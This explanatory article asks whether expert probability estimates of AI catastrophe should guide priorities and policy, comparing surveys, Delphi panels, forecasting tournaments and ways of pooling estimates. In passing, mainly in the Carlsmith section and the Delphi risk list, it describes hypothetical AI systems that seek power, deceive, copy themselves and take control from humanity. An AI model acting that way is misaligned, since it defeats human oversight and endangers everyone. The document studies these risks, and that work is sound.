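# Should expert probability estimates of catastrophic risk guide priorities and policy?

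## What does it mean to give a probability to a catastrophe that has never happened?

There has never been a global nuclear war, a laboratory-built pandemic that killed billions, or an AI system that wiped out its makers, so nobody can estimate the probability of these disasters by counting past cases. Researchers, trained forecasters and company staff still give probabilities for them, and funders, campaigners and governments use the numbers when deciding which dangers deserve money or laws. People have long disagreed about whether they should, partly over the evidence and partly over what a probability is.

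The dispute reached the general press in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), publicly agreed with him on 9 September. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, quoted Hubinger as saying, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger called the risk from present models low in a follow-up, which HuffPost Greece reprinted in *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. He was worried about superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability, arising from systems that improve themselves.

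Newspapers soon changed the details of the estimate. The Irish Times credited it to a "whistleblower" and moved the deadline to 2030, and the Canadian newspaper L'Express attributed it to Coxon, whose post, quoted above, gave a date but no percentage. The change of date matters because 10% over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, while 10% by the end of 2030 is about 2.5% a year. The phrase "more than 10%" also sets no upper limit, so someone who believes 11% and someone who believes 90% could both sign it.

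Reactions were divided. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that companies might use such statements as marketing before they list their shares, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic araştırmacısı*. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but said in the same interview that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Tim Harford discussed the interview in a Financial Times column that month. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that the public hears "10%" from a head of alignment science and takes it for an expert measurement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor republished their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

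### Three routes to a probability

Car insurance is an easy case. To estimate the chance that a driver will crash next year, an insurer counts crashes among similar drivers, such as those in the same city, and then narrows the group by age or type of car. If 400 out of 10,000 such drivers crashed last year, the estimate is 4%. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that the choice of past data might shift such an estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate, and the insurer can check the estimate against next year's claims. The estimate is an objective probability, meaning it comes from observed frequencies or a tested model.

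Asteroids are harder, because nobody has recorded the impacts that matter most, so the estimate has to rely partly on physics. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) used a model of the real population to generate five million simulated asteroids, each roughly 140 metres across or larger. They then used a NASA service to compute each orbit for 150 years. Three asteroids hit the Earth. Dividing three by five million asteroids and 150 years gives an impact rate of 4 in a billion per asteroid per year. Astronomers had found 10,502 real asteroids of this size by mid-2023, which the team took to be 46% of the total, so there should be about 22,800. Multiplying that total by the impact rate gives about 9 impacts in 100,000 years, or one every 11,000 years.

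Three hits is a tiny sample. Two would have given an estimate of 6 in 100,000, and four would have given 12. But other astronomers have made estimates since 1941 using quite different methods, and the ones Nugent and colleagues list range from about 1 to 50 in 100,000, with two from the 2020s at 4. That range is wide by an insurer's standards but small for an event nobody has observed.

An asteroid 140 metres across may devastate only a region. Researchers estimate how often asteroids that could end a civilisation strike by extrapolating from smaller impacts, which are much more common. US government sensors had recorded 748 fireballs by July 2018, and *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) reports that their energies follow a power law over about three orders of magnitude. This means that the number of fireballs drops by a fixed factor each time the energy goes up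 tenfold. If the pattern continues beyond the data, researchers can use it to calculate the rate of giant impacts.

A pattern in smaller events does not always hold for larger ones. Several groups had extrapolated from smaller asteroids to those more than 10 kilometres wide, the size that probably killed the dinosaurs, and expected about seven impacts per billion years. Simulations of how asteroids leave the main belt gave between 0.5 and 1. Nesvorný and Roig (2017), in *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids*, traced most of the gap to the assumption that a large asteroid near the Earth is as likely to hit it as a small one. Small asteroids drift under the faint push of their own heat radiation until they reach a zone at the belt's inner edge that sends them onto Earth-crossing orbits. Large ones barely drift and leave the belt elsewhere, and each has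 about half the chance of hitting the Earth. The extrapolation was too high by roughly a factor of ten, and better physics could show why.

Estimates differ even on how often small asteroids hit Earth. Satellite records suggest that a 10-metre object arrives about once a decade, within a factor of two, according to *NEOMOD 2* (2023), a population model by David Nesvorný and colleagues. Their next version, *NEOMOD 3* (2024), implies a rate about four times lower. The chance of being hit is still the objective part of asteroid risk, and estimates of the death toll have weaker support. Nugent and colleagues point out that models of the global effects (dust, fires, years of failed harvests) are difficult to validate, and that researchers have to use volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests as stand-ins.

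Hubinger's figure is a judgement and did not come from either of these methods. In his posts he gives reasons for it, mainly that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence and that AI is improving itself faster than expected, but he gives no calculation that leads from those reasons to 10%. Such a figure is usually called a subjective probability, or credence. It is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something, given what they know. People call their credence in an existential catastrophe caused by AI p(doom), often without giving a definition or a date.

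The routes overlap. An insurer uses judgement to decide which drivers count as similar, and the 46% in the asteroid calculation is an average of three published estimates that range from 38% to 55%. People have also built models for parts of the AI question. Narayanan and Kapoor mention attempts to predict how much computation a human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain, though such a model doesn't cover whether anybody could control the AI.

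Estimates based on an explicit model can also disagree widely. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published probabilities for 13 kinds of hazard. In one case, two sets of researchers estimated the chance that experiments altering influenza viruses would accidentally start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment then fails, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million because they used different inputs.

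Extrapolation has its own problems when people cause the catastrophe. There have been enough terrorist attacks to plot deaths against frequency, and *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, considers doing the same for AI. AI has caused too few deaths for a trend line. A line drawn anyway would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, and it would describe today's systems, which are not the ones that worry people.

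### The reference class problem

Every frequency depends on which past cases you count, known as the reference class. The reference class problem is that one event belongs to many such classes, each with its own rate. The driver above could be counted among city residents, 40-year-olds or owners of red hatchbacks. For insurance, these choices give similar answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies political forecasting, used Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 as a harder example. No country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency.

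In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) asked how often things comparable to AI that exceeds human ability across the board have caused extinctions. If such AI is like a clever new species, the average share of other species that die out is 6.7%. If it is like the other threats that people say could end humanity, such as asteroids and bioweapons, the average chance is about 0.005%. Depending on how he combines the comparisons, his starting estimate for human extinction from such AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

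Some of that range has little to do with AI. The 6.7% is an ordinary weighted average of species data, and a geometric mean of the same data gives 0.5%. Another of his classes, past inventions that looked threatening, contains no extinctions, so the estimate comes from a conventional starting assumption and a count of harmless inventions. That count depends on someone's judgment of which inventions looked threatening. With the assumption he used, nine harmless inventions would imply a 5% chance that the next one causes extinction, and ninety-nine would imply 0.5%.

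Freitas-Groff calls his work rough and offers the figures as starting points. He still finds them useful because they show which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Narayanan and Kapoor look at similar comparisons and conclude that none of them bears on the central unknowns, whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. Human extinction poses another problem, whichever comparison is used. Anyone alive to count past human extinctions would find none, however dangerous the past had been.

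### Risk, uncertainty and belief

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases where a probability comes from symmetry, as with dice, or from statistics on similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for cases where there is no sound basis for grouping them with others. His standard example was business decisions, since each is too unlike the last. Knight knew that people also form estimates under uncertainty and act on them, but he denied that these were measured probabilities. An estimate of the chance of extinction by AI would fall under uncertainty in his scheme, unlike the probabilities a car insurer uses.

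In a 1926 essay, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued instead that a probability is a degree of belief, which shows in the odds at which a person would bet. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached a similar view soon afterwards. Ramsey allowed that probability could also mean frequency in physics, but de Finetti held that every probability is a belief, including the insurer's 4%, which people happen to share because they have seen the same claims records.

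If that is right, Hubinger's number is a probability like any other, and the difference between asteroids and AI must lie elsewhere, perhaps in how far evidence can bring people's estimates together. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is on one theory than on its rival. Suppose two astronomers start at odds of 1 to 10 and 1 to 1,000 that a newly found asteroid will hit the Earth. Measurements of its orbit that are a million times more probable if it will miss than if it will hit leave both astronomers practically certain that it will miss.

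*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), a forum post, contrasts this with AI, where a year without disaster is about as probable if AI is safe as it is if the danger only arrives with more capable systems. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so everyone keeps roughly the odds they started with. The same news can even move people's estimates in opposite directions. When a model finds many unknown software flaws, one observer sees evidence that capability is growing faster than control, while another sees a warning that will prompt regulators to act. The argument is convincing for years without disaster but weaker for experiments, because two theories that agree about last year may still predict different behaviour from the next system tested.

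Planners use the broader term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Deep uncertainty can exist even if every decision-maker has a probability in mind.

### What the number is about

A probability has to refer to a defined event, and writers on this subject define the catastrophe in several ways. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, which the main forecasting studies define as more than 10% of people within five years. Extinction means that everyone dies. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, for instance under a tyranny that never ends. Hubinger spoke only of extinction. Freitas-Groff's range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is also for extinction, which he notes leaves out a future in which people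 survive but permanently lose control to AI. He therefore separately estimated how much of humanity's present resources such AI would come to control, and got anywhere from 5% to 60%. The wider definition is hard to apply in practice because, as the forum post explains, people living through a bad period cannot confirm that recovery will never come, however long the period has lasted.

An estimate also needs to specify how much people will do to reduce the risk. Beard and colleagues assume that most estimates expect people to keep reducing it about as much as they do now, and they note that taking a threat seriously can change the threat. For an asteroid, one can at least state the chance of impact if nobody intervenes. With AI, the same companies produce both the hazard and the precautions, so it is hard to say what "nobody intervenes" would mean.

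Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance will happen. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a 0.01% chance is an expected loss of 800,000, so a hundredfold disagreement about the probability leads to a hundredfold disagreement about the expected loss.

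### Two uses

How reliable a probability estimate needs to be may depend on its use. A foundation choosing between asteroid surveys and AI research spends its own money and needs to know only roughly how the dangers compare. If it misjudges them, it funds the less useful project. A government that restricts the release of AI models burdens developers and users who may think the danger is imaginary, and it owes them an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize only this second use. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, and they accept that companies and other private decision makers may find them helpful.

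Many decisions fall between the two. A US law required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, a target NASA missed by a wide margin. The law needs some public justification because it spends taxpayers' money on a low-probability danger, but it places no restrictions on private individuals.

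## How are the estimates made, and what do they say?

Other AI researchers gave figures in the weeks after Coxon resigned. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that their assumptions differed, since Irving set no deadline and Williams was describing a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Irving spoke in a series of filmed interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, as did Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who gave a figure of at least 10%. The interviewers found people through their own contacts and admit that the group is not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Members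 of safety teams are heavily over-represented.

Researchers who want more systematic estimates use elicitation, a procedure for getting people to state their judgements as probabilities or quantities. At a minimum, everyone gets the same question. In some procedures, participants also read each other's reasons or are paid for accuracy.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The cheapest method is to send many people a questionnaire once. The longest-running example for AI is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Its first round drew 352 people in 2016, and later rounds drew 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

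The new answers date from December 2024, so they were over 18 months old when published. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. For the main question on risk, respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

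A year earlier, the same question had produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The doubling of the median probably doesn't reflect a large change in opinion. Respondents favour round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their answers. Across three wordings of the question in the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. In 2023 that share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording. The mean rose by only two points.

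Researchers also disagree widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that the 25th percentile in the December 2024 survey was 1% and the 75th was 25%. He concludes that an outsider has no consensus to defer to. He is right that the researchers don't agree on a number, but few of them seem to think the risk is zero.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2022 some respondents got a narrower version, which counted only catastrophes caused by a failure to control AI. Its median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the wider version, even though a narrower event cannot be more probable than a wider one that includes it. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports both medians and takes them as a sign that researchers who expect "extremely bad" outcomes largely have extinction in mind. AI Impacts' *FAQ* calls the result robust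 because four versions of the question gave similar medians in 2023, all within a factor of two of each other. But the narrow version's higher median in 2022 suggests that many respondents gave a rough impression of danger rather than working out a probability.

The effect is much bigger for the questions on timing. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two events sound almost the same, and the survey team does not know why the dates are 56 years apart.

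Who chose to answer may also skew the results. The 51% who gave at least 10% were about 760 people, fewer than 4% of those invited, and nobody knows what those who didn't respond would have said. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers unworried by AI had been less likely to open the survey. AI Impacts had tried to prevent this in 2022 by keeping AI risk out of the invitation and usually offering payment, $50 in the final round. Other gaps could bias the result in either direction. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues that supplied the addresses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent people optimistic about what the field can achieve.

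Self-selection can skew estimates heavily. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard University, the people who had chosen to attend answered a version of the AI Impacts question. Their median response was in the 40–60% range.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. They answered about 10%. As Kauk points out, the models have probably learned from published surveys, so their answers are not independent support for the researchers' median.

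### Anonymous rounds

In a Delphi study, a method the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with an eminent colleague. Anyone who misread the question can also correct their answer in the next round, which a one-off survey does not allow.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) divided the dangers of AI into 24 kinds, from loss of privacy to weapons. In three rounds in late 2025, they asked 272 experts how likely each kind was to cause harm at each of five levels of severity over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisational damage to society, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

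The panel's average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks when the experts assumed that organisations and governments would carry on as now, with no extra precautions against AI. It was highest, at 21.5%, for AI with "dangerous capabilities" such as deception, designing weapons and spreading copies of itself. The next highest were AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21% and concentration of power at 18%, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. When the experts assumed practical precautions would be taken, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

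The percentages in this list can't be combined into a total for AI because the categories overlap. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and one disaster could count under several headings. A total could be calculated if the dangers were separate and independent. For example, 18 such dangers, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

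Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for their highest figure. The interval shows roughly how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, but it would be just as narrow if all the experts were wrong in the same way. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief and warn that small changes to the severity scale could push a risk above or below 10%.

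### The 2022 tournament

Survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong, so Tetlock and his colleagues designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to give people a reason to think harder. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, generalists chosen for their record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The other 80 were experts, some in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate and others in existential risk generally.

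Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers put superforecasters and experts in the same teams. Finally, each team read a summary of another team's arguments, and everyone could revise their forecasts once more.

Paying people for accuracy works when a question has an answer within a few years. The organisers can then use a proper scoring rule, a formula that compares forecasts with outcomes and gives the best expected score to people who state their true beliefs. For questions about 2100, the tournament used reciprocal scoring instead. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted the median forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts. They earned money if those predictions were close. This is meant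 to make participants think about the evidence, because the people whose answers they are predicting are also trying to find the truth. A weakness is that participants aren't penalised for a mistake they all share, and someone who knows something the others don't gains nothing by using it.

The main questions were about global catastrophe, in which at least 10% of humanity dies within five years, and human extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median expert gave 20%. For extinction, the medians were 1% and 6%.

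The two groups were much closer on nuclear war than on AI. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, and nuclear specialists put it at 8%. For extinction caused by AI, superforecasters said 0.38% and AI specialists said 3%, about eight times as much. People who cite the tournament sometimes mention only one group. Saeri and colleagues, for instance, give "roughly a 3% chance" of extinction from AI as the forecasters' estimate, but that is the AI specialists' median.

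The most surprising result in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was that neither side changed the other's views much, even though participants had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues argue that people who were weighing evidence impartially would have converged more. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because they wouldn't be around to be proven wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

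The first of those findings has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable should give low short-run estimates and high long-run ones. Arguments may also fail to change people's minds because the two sides interpret little of the evidence in the same way, as with the year without disaster in the previous section. The overestimates are harder to explain innocently, because the worried participants had spent months reading the others' views.

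### Multiplying the steps

A different approach is to break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered the period up to 2070 and used six steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks (65%).
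2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity permanently loses nearly all its power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

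The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

This method lets a critic say which step is wrong, but modest errors compound across the steps. Raising each of Carlsmith's figures by ten percentage points (with the last capped at 100%) would make the final estimate about 13%, and lowering each by ten points would make it 1.6%.

People can also forget that each probability assumes the earlier steps have already happened. If powerful AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, earlier attempts to control them have failed, so the next step may be more likely than it seems today. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy, and it makes the product too low. The product also covers only one route to disaster. Someone who deliberately used AI to start a pandemic could cause an existential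 catastrophe without any of Carlsmith's systems seeking power. On the other hand, a step that reads as one event may require several, which would make the product too high.

Several reviewers of the report filled in their own numbers. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from the AI researcher Nate Soares. Using the same steps made it easier to see where they disagreed but did not bring their estimates much closer together.

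### The figures in 2026

The 2022 tournament ended before ChatGPT came out. Its organisers now run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026, in which participants were asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, with the same 10% threshold as in the tournament. They were asked for separate estimates under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

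The median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as roughly a fivefold difference, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The median expert also attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

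Combining these estimates into one overall probability would require a probability for each world. An earlier report from the panel seemed to give a 23% probability of rapid progress by 2030. But the blogger titotal noticed that experts had been asked to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress best described the world. The average answer was 23%. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered about 25%. The institute has since corrected its wording, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

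The table sets these estimates beside the others in this section.

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
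| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |
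| Panel experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi experts, late 2025, no new precautions | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | Late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Carlsmith alone, 2021 | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2070 | 5% (his own estimate) |

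Much of the apparent conflict comes from the different thresholds in the second column. Ten per cent of humanity is more than 800 million people, while $100 billion is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which killed fewer than 2,000. "Catastrophic" in a headline therefore refers to very different disasters depending on whether the headline draws on the Delphi study or the expert panel.

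The panel's estimates depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. For an event that kills 10% of humanity by the same year, the median was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. The same experts answered both questions in the same weeks, so optimism or pessimism isn't needed to explain the difference.

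Some disagreement remains when the events are similar. The panel's median expert thought that, if the smaller event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying that by 62% gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% for a harsher threshold by a slightly earlier date, and for only one of their 24 risks. Their estimate may be higher partly because they counted damage to democracy or privacy and assumed no new precautions. The panel's forecasters could take government reactions into account, and some expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before deaths reached 10% of humanity. But the two studies also asked different people, and the published figures don't show how much of the gap that explains.

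On some questions, superforecasters expect more from AI than experts do. In the 2026 wave, their median for the smaller event was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

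### Combining estimates that disagree

Most of the figures in the table are medians, but the Delphi figure is a mean. When estimates are this scattered, the choice between mean and median can change the result greatly. If five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, the mean is 12.2% and the median is 1%.

The case for the mean is strongest if one of the five experts is right and you have no idea which. You would then give each a one-fifth chance of being right, which makes the overall probability the mean of their estimates. The expert who says 50% contributes ten percentage points alone, and it is reasonable to take that seriously, since a one-in-five chance that she is right already implies at least a 10% risk. But one person can dominate the result. If she said 90% instead, the mean would rise to 20%, whereas if the lowest expert said one in a billion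 instead of 0.01%, it would hardly change.

Neither change affects the median. It describes what an expert in the middle of the group thinks, and it is a sensible choice for a survey of strangers because a few careless or provocative answers cannot distort it. But it also discards information. If the two highest estimates both rose to 90%, the median would still be 1%.

A third option is the geometric mean of odds, which the forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla recommended in a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 10% becomes 1 to 9 and 50% becomes 1 to 1. To combine the five experts, you multiply their odds, take the fifth root, and convert the result back into a probability:

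$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{5}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/5}\approx 0.0102,\qquad p\approx 1.0\%.$$

This is close to the median here, but it uses every estimate. Moving from 0.01% to 0.1% counts about as much as moving from 1% to 10%. That seems right for rare events, because people's estimates of them differ by factors of ten.

The geometric mean works better with odds than with raw probabilities, because with odds the result is the same whether you start from catastrophe or survival. The geometric mean of the five probabilities of catastrophe is 0.9%, but the geometric mean of the five probabilities of survival is 85%, which implies a 15% chance of catastrophe.

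The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after their estimates are combined. Suppose they all learn something that is ten times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, each expert multiplies her odds by ten. The geometric mean of odds then gives 9.3% in either order, while the ordinary mean gives 31% if the experts update first and 58% if their estimates are combined first.

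This method is too sensitive to very low answers, whereas the mean is too sensitive to very high ones. If the expert with the lowest estimate had said one in a billion, the combined estimate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and a single answer of zero would bring it to zero. Some survey respondents do answer 0%, though few of them can have meant that the event is impossible. The method suits a small group of experts who have thought about their numbers and are judging much the same evidence with some random error. If the experts instead have rival theories of how AI will develop, and only one theory can be right, the mean is better justified.

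## How accurate have experts been where the outcome is known?

The averaging methods above treat all experts alike, which is reasonable if nobody knows who the better judges are. On some political and technical questions, researchers have found out by collecting forecasts and waiting for the outcomes.

### Political forecasts

Tetlock started the best-known study in the mid-1980s. Over about twenty years he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and in 2005 he published the results as *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked for probabilities on questions such as whether a country's debt would rise, fall or stay about the same. Many questions had three possible answers, so he compared the experts with random guessing, which would in effect give each answer a probability of one third. The experts had trouble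 beating that baseline. Paal reports in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* that they tended to be overconfident and that curious, open-minded newspaper readers did at least as well. On questions more than five years ahead, the experts' accuracy was close to that of guessing.

Later studies mostly compare forecasters by their Brier score, a proper scoring rule. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it didn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers use a version twice as large, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

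In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US spy agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament with about 500 questions, such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 in the next year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited 3,365 volunteers. By the project's own account, its best forecasts were 35–72% more accurate than those of the four rival teams. They also beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 34%.

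Most of the gain came from finding good forecasters. The project picked the top 2%, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams. It also gave forecasters about an hour of training in probability. It combined the forecasts with an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records who updated often. The algorithm then moved the result further from 50%, because if several people each say 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence may justify more than 70%.

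Tetlock reports in his 2015 book *Superforecasting* that about 70% of superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters, stayed in that group from one year to the next. Some people in any group picked after the fact will have been lucky, but luck alone could not explain so many staying. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives an error score of 0.146 for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters, a quarter lower than the 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. It also notes that tournament organisers choose questions with a date and a clear answer, which real decisions often lack.

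Most of these questions had answers within months. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment tried a longer horizon in a tournament that began in 2017, with 1,375 participants and 240 questions over three years. The average horizon was 521 days, about four times as long as in the American tournament. The organisers provided no training or teams, and participants couldn't revise a forecast after the first week. The best 2% still finished 0.36 standard deviations ahead of the field, compared with 0.37 for the first forecasts of the American superforecasters.

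Those two figures compare people with others in the same tournament. They suggest that good forecasters keep their lead at 17 months, but everyone could be less accurate at that horizon. Ordinary forecasters in Norway did do worse than their American counterparts. Paal attributes this mainly to the lack of training, teams and updating, though the longer horizon may have contributed.

### Weighting experts by their record

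Well before these tournaments, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts by their accuracy. His "classical model" is meant for scientific and engineering quantities that nobody can measure in time for a decision, such as how fast a contaminant will spread. The British government and the US Environmental Protection Agency have both used it.

An analyst first prepares seed questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. For each question, an expert usually gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If she is well calibrated, the true answer will fall in them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

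Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten seed questions. Anna's true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 times in the four ranges. Ben's fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 times, so four of the ten lie outside the span that he was 90% sure of, when he should have expected one. The calibration score is

$$C=P\left(\chi^2_3\ \ge\ 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of seed questions, $s_i$ is the share of true answers that fell in each range, and $p_i$ is the share that should have. The right-hand side is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they diverge. $C$ is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The right-hand side comes to 0.89 for Anna and 6.2 for Ben, which gives them calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.10.

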